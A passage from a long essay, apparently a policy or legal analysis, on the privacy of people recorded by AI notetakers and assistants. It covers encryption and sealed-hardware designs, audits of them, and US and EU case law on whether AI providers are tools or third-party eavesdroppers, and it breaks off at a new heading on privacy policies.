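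Character.AI's users had also told the chatbots about other people. Someone who confided in a chatbot about a relationship probably described their partner too, and excluding minors' accounts doesn't remove what a parent typed about a child. These people are in Carla's position. The objections focused on account holders, which is understandable given what children had disclosed, but a duty to honour users' deletion requests would not give a partner or child any say.

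Calls at work may be safer if the provider goes bankrupt. The 23andMe judge repeated the principle that a bankrupt company has no greater rights than it had before bankruptcy. If a provider holds Ana's calls only to process them on her employer's instructions, a buyer shouldn't gain the right to train on them. The employer can strengthen this protection with a contract that bans other uses and requires deletion when the service ends. Ben would benefit from such a contract, but he would have no part in negotiating it and might not be able to enforce it himself.

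## The view that providers should be unable to read conversations

If the company behind Ana's notetaker went bankrupt, Ben would depend on a contract he had no part in. Some cryptographers and engineers would rather build the notetaker so that the company never has a readable copy of the call. It would then have nothing to sell, train on or give to a court. This would also protect Carla without anyone having to find her or ask her anything.

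Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a 2024 account of the company's AI servers, argues against relying on promises. If a cloud service says it doesn't log conversations, outside researchers generally can't check. Even a company that intends to keep that promise may fail, because an update can accidentally add logging, and an engineer fixing a failing server may copy users' data in the process.

Apple was promoting its own product, but academics have made a similar argument. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) point out in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* that developers are running short of human-written text and have been quietly changing their terms to train on more customer data. End-to-end encryption protects messages whether or not users read those terms. The sender's device scrambles each message, and only the recipient's device holds the key to unscramble it, so the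 company carries text it can't read. A hacker, a curious employee or a government that obtains the messages from the company can't read them either.

Knodel and colleagues want AI features to meet the same standard. An assistant should process encrypted messages on the user's own device where possible. When that isn't possible, no outsider should be able to see or use the content, and the system should use it only to answer that user's request. They also rule out using the messages to train any model that other people can query, because models sometimes reproduce their training text, and Ben's remark about Carla could turn up in a stranger's chat.

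### Processing on the user's device

In the simplest design, a speech model on Ana's laptop transcribes the call, a small language model on the same laptop summarises it, and the transcript and summary stay there. Knodel and colleagues consider this the safest option and fully compatible with end-to-end encryption. Zhu and Callison-Burch recommend that assistants that listen to conversations offer on-device processing, encrypt whatever they store on the device, and tell everyone when they are recording.

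Ana still has a searchable transcript, and so does anyone who gets into her laptop. She also has to trust the software. In *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, a blog post for the encrypted messaging app Signal, jlund (2025) warns that a local model with the right permissions could scan someone's files to build an advertising profile without the files leaving the laptop.

### End-to-end encrypted storage

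Ana may want the transcript on her phone as well. With end-to-end encrypted storage, her laptop encrypts the file before uploading it, and only her own devices hold the key. Apple's Advanced Data Protection does this for most iCloud data, including notes and voice memos. Users have to switch it on, and Knodel and colleagues note that it doesn't cover mail, contacts or calendars. If Ana put "Carla, chemo" in her calendar, Apple could still read the entry.

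A government can also press the company to weaken or remove the protection. In February 2025, the press reported that the British government had ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted backups. Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new British users that month.

A more basic limitation of encrypted storage for a notetaker is that an ordinary AI model can't summarise scrambled text. A technique called fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without unscrambling it, but Knodel and colleagues cite an estimate by Zama, a company that develops the technique, that this would cost about $5,000 for each word an average-sized language model produces. At that rate, a 200-word summary of Ana's call would cost about $1 million. A provider that writes summaries on ordinary servers therefore has to read the call first, and encrypting the file afterwards protects Ben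 only from then on.

### Processing in sealed server hardware

The third design lets a server process the conversation without letting the server's owner read it. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer isolated from the rest of the machine and from its administrators. Apple uses the design for Private Cloud Compute, Meta for WhatsApp's Private Processing and Google for Private AI Compute. Google's version is the closest to a notetaker because, according to TechInformed, the company's Recorder app uses it to summarise recordings.

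Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the procedure in detail. Suppose Ana asks WhatsApp to summarise a group chat in which Ben has written about Carla's treatment.

Ana's phone first obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it is running the real WhatsApp without revealing whose phone it is. It then contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which hides her internet address while Meta's system chooses a server. This would make it hard for an insider who had tampered with one server to steer her request there.

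The key exchange comes next. Ana's phone sends a random number, and the sealed machine creates a fresh pair of keys, a public one for the phone and a private one that stays inside. The processor also computes a digital fingerprint of the software that is running. It then signs a report that ties together the fingerprint, the public key and the random number. This report is called remote attestation, and the phone checks it before sending any messages:

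- The signature must trace back to AMD, the maker of the processor, which shows that the chip is genuine.
- The random number must match, so nobody can reuse an old report.
- The fingerprint must carry proof that it appears in a log kept by a third company, Cloudflare.

If everything matches, the phone encrypts the chat so that only that machine can open it. The machine writes the summary, returns it and keeps no copy. If Ana asks a follow-up question, her phone has to send the earlier exchange again. Apple's servers also discard their disk encryption keys at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

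The log is meant to stop Meta from secretly changing the software. If Meta installed a version that copied chats and didn't log it, phones would refuse to connect. If Meta did log it, researchers could obtain the program and find the copying. This works only if someone inspects the program. Meta also keeps its AI models and their standing instructions private. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind an entry in its own log, so a version that copied chats could run for weeks before outsiders saw it.

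The designs also protect against different people.

| Who wants Ben's words | Device only | Encrypted storage | Sealed processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker in the provider's systems | Finds nothing | Finds scrambled files | Has to break the seal while the request is running |
| A court, or a buyer of the bankrupt provider | Gets nothing from the provider | Gets scrambled files and some metadata | Gets no messages once the reply has gone out |
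| Someone who opens Ana's unlocked laptop | Reads them | Reads them | Reads whatever Ana has saved |

A careful provider would combine these protections, for example by transcribing on the device or in sealed hardware and then encrypting the saved file. Knodel and colleagues would object to calling sealed processing end-to-end encryption. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that have withstood decades of attempts to solve them, while the security of sealed hardware depends on the chip's design, its manufacture and whoever has had physical access to it since.

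### What auditors and attackers found

Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine Private Processing before launch. In *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) reported 28 problems, eight of them high-severity. They found no sign that Meta could read messages during processing or keep them afterwards. But several of the safeguards described above had flaws. Insiders could have manipulated the credentials to single out particular users, phones didn't check that an attestation was fresh, and researchers couldn't have reliably listed every version of the software handling messages. Meta fixed all of these flaws. Of the eight high-severity problems, it fully resolved six and partly resolved two.

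Two weaknesses are harder to remove. Outsiders can't rebuild the software from public source code to confirm that it matches what Meta runs. Phones also accepted attestations from chips that might not have been Meta's, so an attacker who extracted the secret key from one suitable AMD chip might have been able to impersonate a sealed server. According to Meta's updated paper, the company now logs the identities of authorised machines, which should make such impersonation harder.

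Hess and colleagues didn't attempt physical attacks, but other researchers have. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) describes a device, built for under $1,000, that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers used it to extract Intel attestation keys, which let an ordinary computer pass as a sealed one, and to take secret keys from a program running in AMD's sealed environment. The attacker needs administrator rights and physical access to the server. Most hackers don't have both, but a provider's data centre staff may, and the hardware is supposed to keep them out too. The anonymous routing limits the damage, because someone who broke into one server still couldn't choose to receive Ana's chats.

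Google commissioned its own review from the security firm NCC Group, which began work in spring 2025 (NCC Group, *Public Report*, 2025). InfoQ (2025) reports that NCC Group found the design in line with privacy and security guidelines. The aggregator Particle News adds that the reviewers found a timing weakness in the relay that hides users' addresses, and flaws that could let an attacker take the service offline. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, concludes that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications but still adds a significant layer of defence. That seems fair. Sealed processing is much better than an ordinary server on which administrators can read everything, but it doesn't justify telling Ben that nobody could ever see his words.

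### Recall and the unprotected end

All of these designs leave Ben's words readable on Ana's device, because she has to read them. Knodel and colleagues compare this to a letter, which your friend can show to somebody else however secretly you delivered it. They add that software differs from a letter because an app can send out copies without Ana deciding to share them.

Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature announced in May 2024, shows how an assistant can get around message encryption without breaking it. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores it in a searchable database so that people can find what they have seen on their computer. If Ana had a Signal chat with Ben open, Recall could capture it after Signal had decrypted it for her. The screenshot would remain even if Ben had set his messages to disappear after a day.

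After a backlash from security experts, Microsoft withdrew Recall and revised it. The new version was opt-in and required Windows Hello, which checks the user's face, fingerprint or PIN, according to Neowin's *Windows 11 Recall will fail to capture Signal chats*. In *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024), Microsoft argued that keeping information on the computer improves privacy but conceded that it creates new security challenges. Users can also exclude apps and delete screenshots, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft has simply given us no other option*.

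These changes give Ana more control but do little for Ben, who can't see her settings and may not know that she uses Recall. In May 2025 Signal responded by making its Windows 11 app appear blank in screenshots. It used a Microsoft setting meant to prevent films from being copied, because Recall gave app developers no proper way to opt out. jlund complained that Recall already excluded private browser windows by default and that private messages deserved at least as much care.

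Signal's solution can interfere with screen readers and magnifiers, so a blind user may have to turn it off, which removes the protection from Ben's messages. Ana can also turn it off, after a warning. Still, Signal was right to make it the default, because most people leave default settings alone, so Ben is usually protected on Ana's computer without having to ask her.

Personal agents raise the same problem in a more serious form. Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, said at the SXSW conference in March 2025 that an agent that books concert tickets and tells your friends about it needs access to your browser, credit card, calendar and messaging app, and will almost certainly send what it reads to a cloud server. jlund wrote that such agents could break "the blood-brain barrier between applications and operating systems" and asked makers of operating systems to let apps block agents'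 access. That would protect Ben even if Ana's agent was careless, but it would also stop Ana from using an agent on her own messages. This is again the dispute over whether Ben should have a veto, except that the app's developer would exercise it for him.

### What providers and users give up

Models that fit on a phone are weaker than the larger ones that run on servers. Apple's main on-device model had about three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, while the largest models can have trillions. A small model may be good enough to transcribe a call and list who is taking which clients, but it is less likely to manage a long negotiation over cover for Carla. Sealed servers can run much larger models. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes running the company's most demanding tasks, including those in which an agent uses other software, on sealed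 machines in Google's data centres.

But a capable agent often has to contact the outside world, which reveals information. WhatsApp's sealed assistant can search the web, and its search terms pass through Meta's ordinary systems to a search engine as readable text. Meta limits each search to 100 characters, allows at most five per request, doesn't attach the user's identity and lets users turn searching off. A 100-character search can still include a name and a diagnosis. Sealed hardware therefore solves only part of the problem for personal agents, because an email to a client leaves the sealed machine when the agent sends it.

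Small companies can fairly object to the cost. Apple removed the remote access tools that engineers normally use to repair servers and had to write replacements that reveal only a few approved measurements. A startup selling a notetaker can't design its own chips, but it can rent sealed machines from the large cloud companies, and InfoQ mentions OpenPCC, a free framework for this kind of private processing. Many providers may lose more by giving up training data. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a commentary on Apple's design, points out that a company can't keep a promise to retain nothing if it also trains on what passes through, so a provider that makes this promise can't train on Ben's calls. People who hold this view see that as a reason to adopt the design.

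All sealed systems require trust in hardware makers. Meta places attacks in which it colludes with its suppliers outside the scope of its defences. InfoQ quotes a commenter who worries that a chip maker holds the keys and could be compelled to share access. For its machines at Google, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers for any component that could leak user data, and keeps a permanent ledger of the hardware. Apple announced that the full set of protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview. This is safer than relying on one company, though a government with authority over both manufacturers could still pressure them. Google's own system requires more trust, because Google runs its largest models on its own chips and describes their protection only as "comparable to a typical TEE" (trusted execution environment).

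The hardest objection is that a provider that can't read conversations can't notice abuse, such as a stalker using its assistant to sift through a victim's messages or a fraudster's phone agent calling pensioners. Character.AI could give users risk scores only because it could read their chats. Sealed systems can still run some checks internally. WhatsApp's can classify a request without letting Meta learn the result, and Meta disguises the volume of traffic to the classifiers so that nobody can infer the result from it. The software can therefore refuse a dangerous request, but Meta can't use the result to investigate the person who made it or to warn a victim.

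Supporters can reply that recipients can still report abuse, since someone who receives a threatening message can read it and show it to the police. This works for threats and scams, but a victim of stalking may never find out that software has analysed her messages. Supporters also fear that a detection system could be put to other uses, since the same software can check for fraud or for political dissent. The cryptographer Matthew Green asked in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025) whom an agent with access to all of someone's messages would really work for, since a government could demand that it search them. Public logs would help researchers see that a company had added a new check, though they would learn less if the list of things to look for was in a private model.

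## Whether the AI provider is the user's tool or a third party

A provider that can't read Ana's calls also has a good defence to the main legal claim against AI notetakers. That claim usually depends on whether the provider is Ana's tool or a third party listening in. If it is her tool, she is just taking notes, but if it is a third party, section 631 of California's Penal Code requires Ben's consent, and Ana's employer may be liable for helping the provider.

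Two telephone cases show the difference between a tool and a third party. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man taped his own call and later played the tape to other people. The California Court of Appeal found no violation of section 631, because "only a third party can listen secretly to a private conversation". Ten years later, in *Ribas*, the California Supreme Court held that Joan Clark broke the law if, as alleged, she listened in on an extension. Judges now have to decide whether AI software is more like the tape recorder or a third-party listener such as Clark.

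### The two tests

Both tests come from lawsuits about websites. The weight-loss company Noom used software from FullStory to replay its visitors' keystrokes, mouse clicks and scrolling. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal judge in northern California held that FullStory was an extension of Noom because it stored the recordings for Noom to analyse and the plaintiffs had not alleged that FullStory used the data itself. Under this extension test, a provider that only handles communications for its customer is a tool, like the tape recorder in *Rogers*.

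Another judge in the same district rejected that approach in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), which concerned similar software. Judge Susan Illston later set out the reasons in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (2025), a Northern District of California decision. The second clause of section 631 forbids reading a message in transit without everyone's consent, and the third forbids using what someone learned that way. If a company violated the second clause only when it used the message, the third would add almost nothing. The *Javier* judge also pointed out that the court in *Ribas* never considered what Clark meant to do with what she heard. Under the resulting capability test, a provider is a third party if it could use the communication for its own purposes, whether or not it does.

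Applied to Ana's call with Ben, the tests give different answers only for some providers.

| What the provider does with the call | Extension test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Receives nothing, because the software runs on Ana's laptop | Tool | Tool |
| Stores it under a contract that forbids any use of its own | Tool | Disputed |
| Stores it under terms that allow training, but doesn't train | Tool | Third party |
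| Trains its models on it | Probably a third party | Third party |

The last row matters most for AI companies. The ruling in *Graham* depended on the fact that no one claimed FullStory itself used the data, so a provider that trains on calls can't easily rely on that ruling.

The capability test suits Ben's position better, because he can't find out during a call what the provider will do with his words. But almost any company that stores readable audio could use it for another purpose. In *Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services* (2024), a federal judge in Washington state let a claim proceed partly because nothing showed that Amazon's call software was "incapable of using the data for any other purpose". If judges take that literally, a contractual ban won't be enough, and only a design such as sealed processing will satisfy the test. Ordinary cloud voicemail could then require the caller's permission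 too.

Some judges have gone further and treated any legally separate company as a third party. Illston found that approach less helpful. It would make the provider an eavesdropper even if it only stored the file.

### From call centres to a pizza order

*Ambriz v. Google* raised the same dispute over AI that listens to telephone calls. The plaintiffs had phoned companies that used Google's call-centre software and said they didn't know Google was listening. Google argued that it merely supplied a tool and did not train its models on the calls. The judge refused to dismiss the case on February 10, 2025, according to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025). The argument about training might have won the case under the extension test if the evidence supported it, but it was much less useful under the capability test, which the judge applied. The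 judge also accepted that Google could have read the calls in transit, because it allegedly learned their contents before its business customer did or at the same moment.

In *Taylor*, the AI system answered the phone itself. Eliza Taylor called a Domino's in Delano, California, and heard an automated voice thank her for calling Domino's. She gave it her name, address and credit card number. The voice was software from ConverseNow, which serves more than a thousand restaurants in 43 states. Taylor alleged that nobody had told her another company was on the call.

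Illston adopted the capability test on August 11, 2025, and refused to dismiss the case. She relied on ConverseNow's website, which described a "self-learning system" that improved by processing millions of conversations a month, and on its privacy policy, which covered using information to improve its products and advertisements. Human agents sometimes listened in to finish complicated orders and help the system learn. She added that even under the capability test, a company violates the third clause of section 631 only if it actually uses what it obtained. She also let a claim go ahead under section 632, which requires a confidential conversation (Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025)).

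ConverseNow reasonably objected that it was a party to the conversation because Domino's had routed the call to it. It is odd to call the voice that takes your order an eavesdropper. Illston answered that callers dial Domino's and believe they are speaking to Domino's. That seems right on the facts alleged, but the caller knew something was listening because it had answered her, so her complaint is about who was listening.

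Whether a claim goes ahead can depend on the details alleged in the complaint. *Yockey v. Salesforce, Inc* (2024), an earlier decision of the same court, concerned chat software that companies such as the health provider Kaiser used on their websites. The judge applied the capability test in 2023 but still dismissed the claim, because the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that Salesforce could do anything with the chats except pass them to Kaiser. The claim went ahead after the plaintiffs added allegations that Salesforce trained its AI models on the chats. By November 2025 a judge in southern California had also adopted the capability test in *Valencia v. Invoca*, which concerned software that turns customers' calls into searchable transcripts and reports (Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*).

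On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. No company lost any of these cases on the evidence. One federal trial judge's choice of test also does not bind another.

### A federal exception for the phone company

Megan Lisota, a dental patient in Illinois, sued only under the federal Wiretap Act and lost. She had called a clinic that used Heartland Dental for administrative work. Heartland, which is affiliated with more than 1,700 practices according to DrBicuspid's *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO*, had moved its clinics to a phone system run by RingCentral, whose software transcribed calls as they happened, summarised them and analysed callers' tone. Heartland used the results to find missed chances to book appointments.

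The Wiretap Act exempts interception by a communications provider "in the ordinary course of its business". Some courts apply this exception only when the provider needs the interception, at least to some degree, to supply its service, while others accept any legitimate business purpose.

Judge Lindsay Jenkins held in January 2026 that RingCentral was exempt even on the narrower reading (*Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC* (2026), U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois). RingCentral sold an "AI-powered business communications platform", which it couldn't supply without listening to calls. Lisota replied that training models for other customers had nothing to do with connecting patients to dentists. Jenkins thought training was at least "incidental" to the service. She distinguished earlier cases in which Google had scanned emails to target advertising, because advertising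 only pays for a service, whereas training directly improves it.

That distinction makes sense, but her reasoning lets a company's marketing influence how much it may listen. Only a phone company that advertises AI analysis can say that analysing calls is part of its ordinary business, even though its calls sound the same to the caller as any other company's.

Lisota tried to address this in an amended complaint filed on February 3. She alleged that the AI tools were a separate, optional product and added a claim for intrusion upon seclusion, the tort of prying into someone's private affairs (National Law Review's *When AI Answers the Phone* (2026)). Jenkins dismissed the case again on July 24, this time without permission to amend, according to Becker's *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental*.

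Heartland also argued that it was a party to the calls and could consent to the recording. Covington's *Use of AI Call Center Without Consent Not a Federal Wiretap Violation* (2026) notes that Jenkins did not need to decide this in January. It was unclear whether Heartland's staff or the clinic's had answered, and Lisota said she had meant to call only the clinic.

The ruling may help Zoom or Microsoft more than Otter. Zoom and Microsoft transmit the meetings, so they can argue that their assistants are part of the communication service. Otter joins meetings that another company transmits, so it would first have to show that it provides a communication service. Federal judges in Illinois have been more receptive to claims about website tracking, according to Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Courts Allow Adtech And Edtech ECPA Claims To Proceed* (2025), so the Wiretap Act may still be usable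 against AI companies despite Lisota's defeat. Farley and Saladrigas expect plaintiffs to favour states with their own wiretap laws.

### The ruling on Otter

*In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation* combines four lawsuits filed in 2025. The lead plaintiff, Justin Brewer, never had an Otter account. He alleges that another participant's notetaker recorded him and that Otter used the recording to train its models. Otter replied that its software acts for the person who invited it.

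In her August 13, 2026 ruling, Judge Eumi K. Lee allowed the main claims to proceed and dismissed others, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). The reasons in the table come mostly from *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, a more detailed account by O'Connell, a consultant to wealth managers.

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
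| Federal Wiretap Act | Proceeds | Ana-style consent by the account holder may not be enough if Otter had a wrongful purpose |
| California wiretapping | Proceeds | Otter allegedly kept conversations and trained on them for itself |
| Illinois voiceprint law | Proceeds | The plaintiffs plausibly allege that Otter collected voiceprints |
| Federal and California computer-access laws | Dismissed | The plaintiffs had not alleged a loss of the required kind |
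| Invasion of privacy | Proceeds for one plaintiff | Only she or he described a call with a medical provider |

Most of the dismissals came with permission to amend. In the case in the last row, Lee held that calling a conversation "private" or "sensitive" doesn't make it a confidential communication unless the plaintiff gives some idea of what people discussed, as Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) explains. Ben could meet that standard by saying that he had talked about a colleague's medical treatment, but this would disclose a little more about Carla.

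Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) says that the plaintiffs may proceed with the argument that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper. Clifford Chance overstates the ruling by describing it as a holding that Otter was one. Otter can still show that it used the data differently or that participants consented. Its chief executive, Sam Liang, did not address the lawsuits directly, but UC Today quotes him as saying that anyone who accuses Otter could accuse every other meeting tool too. He is largely right, at least about tools whose makers train on calls, but that is not a defence to the claims against Otter.

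### Granola and SoundHound

Two complaints from July 2026 apply the theory to different products, and no court has ruled on whether their allegations are true. In *Chamberlain v. Granola*, a Florida woman alleges that Granola's software captured her words through another participant's microphone and speakers. She had no account, so she could not use the setting that keeps meetings out of training. In *The Wave Continues to Build*, Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (2026) regard her attempt to represent people who never used the product as new. Granola does not save audio, but that may not help it, because a company can violate section 631 without making a recording.

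In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a woman phoned a Chipotle restaurant and reached SoundHound's ordering agent. She alleges that the agent transcribed the call and took her name and card number, and that SoundHound kept the data to improve its models and shared some of it with contractors. She heard a message that the call "will be recorded", but argues that it didn't mention a separate AI company using the call for its own purposes (Bleicher and Landis, 2026, *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*). If a court agrees, the usual call-centre announcement won't protect a business whose provider trains on calls.

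Thompson also relies on section 632.7, which doesn't require her to show that the call was confidential. She sued in state court and made no claim under the federal Wiretap Act, probably to keep the case out of federal court.

### Was anyone reading during the call?

Even a third party violates the second clause of section 631 only if it reads a message, or tries to learn its contents, while the message is in transit. In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (2025), Nora Gutierrez had used the chat feature on the shoe company Converse's website, and that feature ran on Salesforce's software. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld judgment for Converse because she had no evidence that Salesforce read her messages, or tried to, while they were in transit. Salesforce had stored them for Converse to open.

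*Gutierrez* was decided after the parties had gathered evidence, so it shows what plaintiffs may eventually have to prove. But the decision is unpublished and doesn't bind later courts, and the judges didn't choose between the two tests. Judge Jay Bybee wrote separately that the first clause of section 631, on tapping telephone wires, shouldn't apply to the internet.

This defence helps a live notetaker less than a chat window, because the notetaker has to process Ben's words as he speaks. A provider that received a finished recording an hour later could argue that the words were no longer in transit. The law would then treat two transcripts of the same call differently because of when the software ran, which has little to do with Ben's privacy. The defence makes more sense for companies that only store messages, as Salesforce apparently did.

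### Whether the plaintiff suffered a real injury

Federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), the Ninth Circuit found no such injury. Ashley Popa had browsed a pet shop's website while Microsoft's software recorded her clicks and mouse movements. She didn't identify anything embarrassing or private that the software had collected, and the judges compared it to a clerk watching shoppers.

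In *Thele v. Google*, the plaintiffs alleged that Google turned on Gemini features by default, letting the AI examine their email, chats and meetings. In July 2026 the judge dismissed the case because they had not identified any personal information that Gemini accessed or explained how the access harmed them. They also couldn't ask for an order to stop it, since they could turn the features off themselves. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that the judge let the plaintiffs amend their complaint, and Bleicher and Landis say the plaintiffs have done so.

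Otter raised the same defence and lost. Lee said at the August hearing that she was "not persuaded" by it, according to *Otter.ai faces skeptical US judge in bid to dismiss privacy litigation* (Miller, 2026). Lisota also had standing, because Jenkins thought secret listening was similar enough to intrusion upon seclusion. So a plaintiff who can point to a recorded conversation is in a better position than one who says that software could have read her mail. Ben would be in the better position, but someone whose old emails Ana's personal agent had searched might not be, because he would probably never learn which ones it had opened.

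A company that wins on standing may also find itself defending the same claim in state court, where the standing rules can be looser.

### The crime-tort dispute

If the account holder agreed to the recording, the plaintiffs suing Otter and Granola must also overcome the federal one-party consent rule. Both sets of plaintiffs rely on the rule's crime-tort exception, which covers interceptions meant to further a crime or tort.

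The plaintiffs suing Otter say its wrongful purpose was to take their conversations and train on them for profit, which they describe as intrusion and conversion, the tort of wrongfully taking someone's property (MoFo). O'Connell reports that Lee found their theory plausible. Chamberlain instead argues that Granola's violations of California's wiretap law and other laws defeat its customer's consent.

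Otter's opponents have the better version. In *Sussman v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999), a case about secret filming by a television reporter, the Ninth Circuit held that the purpose of the recording must be wrongful, and that breaking another law by making the recording isn't enough. Otherwise, in any state that requires all-party consent, every recording made without Ben's agreement would also violate federal law, and the federal one-party consent rule would mean little there.

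Training comes after the interception, so it can at least be a separate purpose, but the plaintiffs must still show that training is a tort. Conversion is a weak fit because courts rarely treat information as property. Intrusion is more promising, although it usually concerns how someone obtained information more than how they later used it. A provider can also argue that it wanted to make money and improve its software, not to injure anyone, though if that defense always succeeded, the exception would hardly ever apply to a business.

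### What California changed in 2026

California's legislature could have settled much of this with SB 690, a bill by Senator Anna Caballero. The original version would have exempted technology used for "a commercial business purpose" from sections 631, 632 and 632.7, and from the state's rules on pen registers, which log whom someone contacts but not what they say, according to Troutman (2026). The bill defined commercial purposes broadly enough that a notetaker's provider could have argued that training was one of them. If that argument had succeeded, it would hardly have mattered whether the provider was Ana's tool.

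The Senate passed the bill 35 to 0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026)). It then stalled, and in summer 2026 the Assembly narrowed it to pen registers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the narrowed version on September 30, 2026 (WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026)). Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 690* (2026), only the Attorney General may sue private companies over pen-register violations on websites and apps. This limit also applies to pending claims in cases filed within two years before the law takes effect.

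Ben's rights over Ana's call therefore stay the same. The law may even lead to more wiretap claims. *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories* (Pan, Kiefer and Landis, 2026) reports that plaintiffs' lawyers are already moving to section 631, although they have more to prove there. Newsom's signing letter asked the legislature to revisit other parts of the wiretap law, which Pan and colleagues take to mean section 631.

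### When a European processor becomes a controller

In Europe, the equivalent question is whether the provider is still a processor. Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a provider that starts deciding the purpose of any processing itself becomes a controller for that processing. Under the European Data Protection Board's 2021 guidelines on the two roles, a provider's role depends more on what it actually does than on what the contract calls it. A processor can choose technical details, such as which software to use, but its customer must decide the purpose and other essentials, such as whose data to process and how long to keep it.

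A provider that trains a general model on Ana's call is therefore a controller for the training, even if it remains a processor for the transcription. The answer is less clear if the provider uses the employer's calls only to train the employer's own version of the software to recognize the employer's product names. That training serves the employer, so the provider could remain a processor if the employer asked for it.

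The French data protection authority, CNIL, said in 2022 that a processor may reuse a customer's data for itself only if the customer gives written permission for that specific reuse, after checking that it is compatible with the original purpose. People must also be told about the reuse, and the provider needs its own legal basis. CNIL thought that improving a cloud service might pass the compatibility check with safeguards, such as anonymising data when the provider doesn't need to identify anyone, but that advertising would hardly ever pass. So a clause in Otter's standard terms that permits training in general wouldn't be enough, even if Ana's employer had accepted it.

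The European Data Protection Supervisor has applied this reasoning to Microsoft. In 2020 it found that Microsoft's licence with EU institutions gave the company so much freedom to change how it processed their data that it could act as a controller. In 2024 the Supervisor ruled that the European Commission had broken the law, partly because its contract for Microsoft 365 did not specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect and for what purposes. The Commission changed its arrangements, and the Supervisor closed the case in July 2025.

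The European approach therefore lies between the two Californian tests. A provider isn't a controller merely because it is technically able to read a call, but a contract that lets it choose its own uses for the data can support treating it as one, even without proof that it trained on the data.

The customer may share responsibility. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a shop that put Facebook's "Like" button on its website was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, though not for what Facebook did afterwards. Ana's employer could similarly be responsible for letting Ben's words reach a provider that trains on calls.

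The consequences also differ. A California court that treats Otter as a third party may award Ben damages. In Europe, a provider can lawfully become a controller, but it must then justify the training and answer the people whose data it uses, including Carla, who has no claim under section 631.

### What would settle the dispute

Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* calls the status of AI providers "a key unsettled issue" in California. It remains unsettled partly because a company that loses a motion to dismiss usually can't appeal until the case ends, and many class actions settle before then. The Ninth Circuit could choose between the tests, but only the California Supreme Court can give a final answer, because section 631 is state law. The Ninth Circuit can ask that court to decide the question.

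The lawsuit against Otter may not be the best case for that purpose, because Otter probably counts as a third party under either test if the evidence shows that it trained on Brewer's conversation. An appeal involving a provider that stores calls but has promised by contract never to use them would force the judges to decide whether a company is an eavesdropper because it could break that promise. A trial record in Otter's case could still settle a lot, including whether the software processed words in transit, which recordings were used for training, and what Otter removed from them beforehand.

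California legislators could avoid the question of capability by borrowing Europe's distinction and treating a provider as Ana's tool only for work that she or her employer requested. Any other use would require Ben's consent. Legislators would have to decide whether a written promise is enough or whether the provider must prove that it can't read the call. The last attempt to amend section 631, in 2025, stalled before they reached that question.

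## Whether consent to AI recording can be informed and free

A law requiring Ben's consent to training would help him only if he knew what he was agreeing to and could safely refuse. The GDPR accepts consent only when a person gives it freely, for a specific purpose and with enough information, and it requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. For his consent to be valid on Ana's call, Ben must know that software is recording him, understand what will happen to the recording, have a real choice, and be able to change his mind. Solove argued that privacy consent rarely meets these conditions. Studies of meetings, smart glasses, homes and clinics give some evidence on each condition.

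### What people in meetings know

Among the American workers in KEYT's survey who had encountered an AI notetaker, 36.5% said they were asked for permission only sometimes, 25.1% said nobody ever asked and the bot just appeared, and 3.6% learned about the recording afterwards. These figures probably overstate how often workers are told, because the group excludes those who never found out about a notetaker. Of all 500 workers surveyed, 18.8% had at some point discovered that a meeting or call was recorded or transcribed without their knowledge.

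Many also didn't know that they might have a right to refuse. Only 35% knew that some states require everyone's consent, and 41.8% didn't know that recording laws applied to work meetings. An employee in California who thinks her manager may record any meeting has little reason to object when a recording bot joins.

A visible bot gives people only part of the information they need for informed consent. The agent in *Jarvis* has its own name, video tile and status display, so people in the meeting will almost certainly notice it. But they can't learn from the tile how long anyone will keep their words or whether a company will train a model on them.

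### What privacy policies explain, and to whom

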